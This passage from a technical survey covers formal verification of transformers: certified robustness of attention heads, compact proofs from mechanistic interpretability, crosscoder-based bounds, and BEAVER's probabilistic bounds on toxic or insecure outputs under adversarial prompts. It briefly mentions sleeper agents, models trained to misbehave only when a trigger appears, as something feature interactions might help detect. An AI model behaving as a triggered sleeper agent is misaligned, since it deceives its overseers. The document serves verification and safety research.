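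They tested this on small image classifiers that treat patches of a handwritten digit as 16 tokens. When pixels could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images they could prove robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8% for a model that distinguishes two digits, but from 0.1% to 1.2% for a model that distinguishes all ten. Tightening the bounds requires information that the intervals discard, such as how a token's score and value change together.

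Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows when such information makes an exact answer possible. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its value along some chosen direction. The head's output in that direction exceeds λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

If the query is fixed, each term depends on one token, so a program can maximize the terms separately and search for the largest possible λ. This also works for lists of permitted words. If each of ten words has 20 permitted substitutes, there are about 10¹³ possible texts, but the program has to solve only 20 such problems, one for each choice of the query word.

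If the query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei gives a relaxation for this problem whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation when the perturbation is small. On every head of GPT-2 small, the relaxation's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

These proofs cover single heads, not GPT-2 as a whole, and the perturbations apply to the normalized vectors that each head reads. The exact method for word lists doesn't extend directly to later layers, where each vector depends on several words and the vectors can no longer vary independently.

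*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) gives a condition under which fixing some input tokens makes a model produce the same output for every permitted choice of the others. The proof adds up the largest changes that attention, the feed-forward layer and the skip connection could cause.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

All these methods treat the weights as numbers to bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model's algorithm makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proofs were about average accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, which is a global property, unlike robustness around one example.

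The models learned to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the largest number therefore gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. A proof can use this explanation to check groups of inputs together, but it has to use a worst-case bound for everything the explanation leaves out. The table shows results for five of the 102 proof strategies, averaged over the models.

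| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the leftover terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify a further path, with a very crude bound on the rest | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 more points. The true accuracy is the same in every row, so the differences in the bound come from what the proofs fail to capture. Among proofs of similar length, explanations that matched the model more faithfully gave better bounds.

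Gross and colleagues identify small, apparently random errors as the main obstacle to extending their proofs to larger models. These errors may cancel in practice, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. If each layer can triple the error it receives and add 1, the bound on the error is 1, 4, 13 and 40 after the first four layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any mechanistic explanation, because a proof tests both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. Later work applied compact proofs to networks that had learned group operations, where a more detailed explanation improved the bound without lengthening the proof. People still had to write these proofs by hand for each model.

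*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes building them automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds are informative only within individual feed-forward layers, not for the full model.

Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because ReLU keeps their effects from combining additively. The researchers therefore trained the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each neuron at a time. In one layer, keeping only each neuron's dominant feature preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10% after ordinary training. They also report early evidence that interactions between features could help detect sleeper agents, models trained to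 misbehave only when a trigger appears.

### Many tokens and a harmful meaning

The robustness proofs cover continuous changes to a word's vector, but a small ball around that vector may contain no other word's vector. Generation is also difficult to verify because every token the model produces becomes part of its next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible responses of 32 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on verifying transformers focused on adversarial robustness rather than the probability of rare outputs.

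Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do bound such probabilities. For one prompt, BEAVER works as follows:

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved sequence. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. If it is finished, let a fixed program check whether it is acceptable.
4. Repeat until every unresolved sequence is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or a limit on model runs is reached.

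If BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.7 and unacceptable ones with 0.2, the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.7 and 0.8. BEAVER does branch and bound over texts and uses the model only to compute probabilities, so it works with any activation and doesn't need regions.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that combined difficult requests with adversarial instructions. They called a prompt risky if the response had more than a 10% chance of failing the check. For toxicity, BEAVER proved that 279 of 300 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, but did not settle the other 20. For Qwen3-4B, it proved that 54 were risky and 142 were safe. Verification took about two minutes per prompt. These are by far the largest transformers discussed here with proved properties, measured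 by parameter count, but each proof covers only one prompt and responses of at most 32 tokens.

BEAVER's search quickly fails as responses get longer. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9, then after 66 tokens even the most likely sequence has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance in the toxicity test. BEAVER would then stop without resolving any response longer than 66 tokens.

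For models that reason before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer. They tested this on insecure code. Among cases where the draft code in the reasoning passed the check, BEAVER proved that the final answer was risky in 22% for one model and 49% for another. The final answer therefore needs its own check even when the reasoning passes, and a bound computed after one sampled chain of reasoning doesn't cover the other chains the model could have written.

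What the proof means also depends on the check, which was a classifier's score for toxicity and a list of 3,294 email addresses for privacy. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) separates computational verification, which proves that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would prove, for example, that a diagnosis is correct. Semantic verification would require a formal description of the world. Using a toxicity classifier avoids that requirement, but the proof is then only as reliable as the classifier.

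Geometry could in principle make the search more efficient. If a relaxation bounded the next-token probabilities for many partial responses at once, BEAVER could handle them as a group. This would require tight bounds through an entire large model for texts that differ in several tokens. Current proofs for complete six-layer transformers only cover changes to the vector of a single word. The earlier study that detected toxic text from activation patterns classified existing texts and didn't prove anything about what a model would write.
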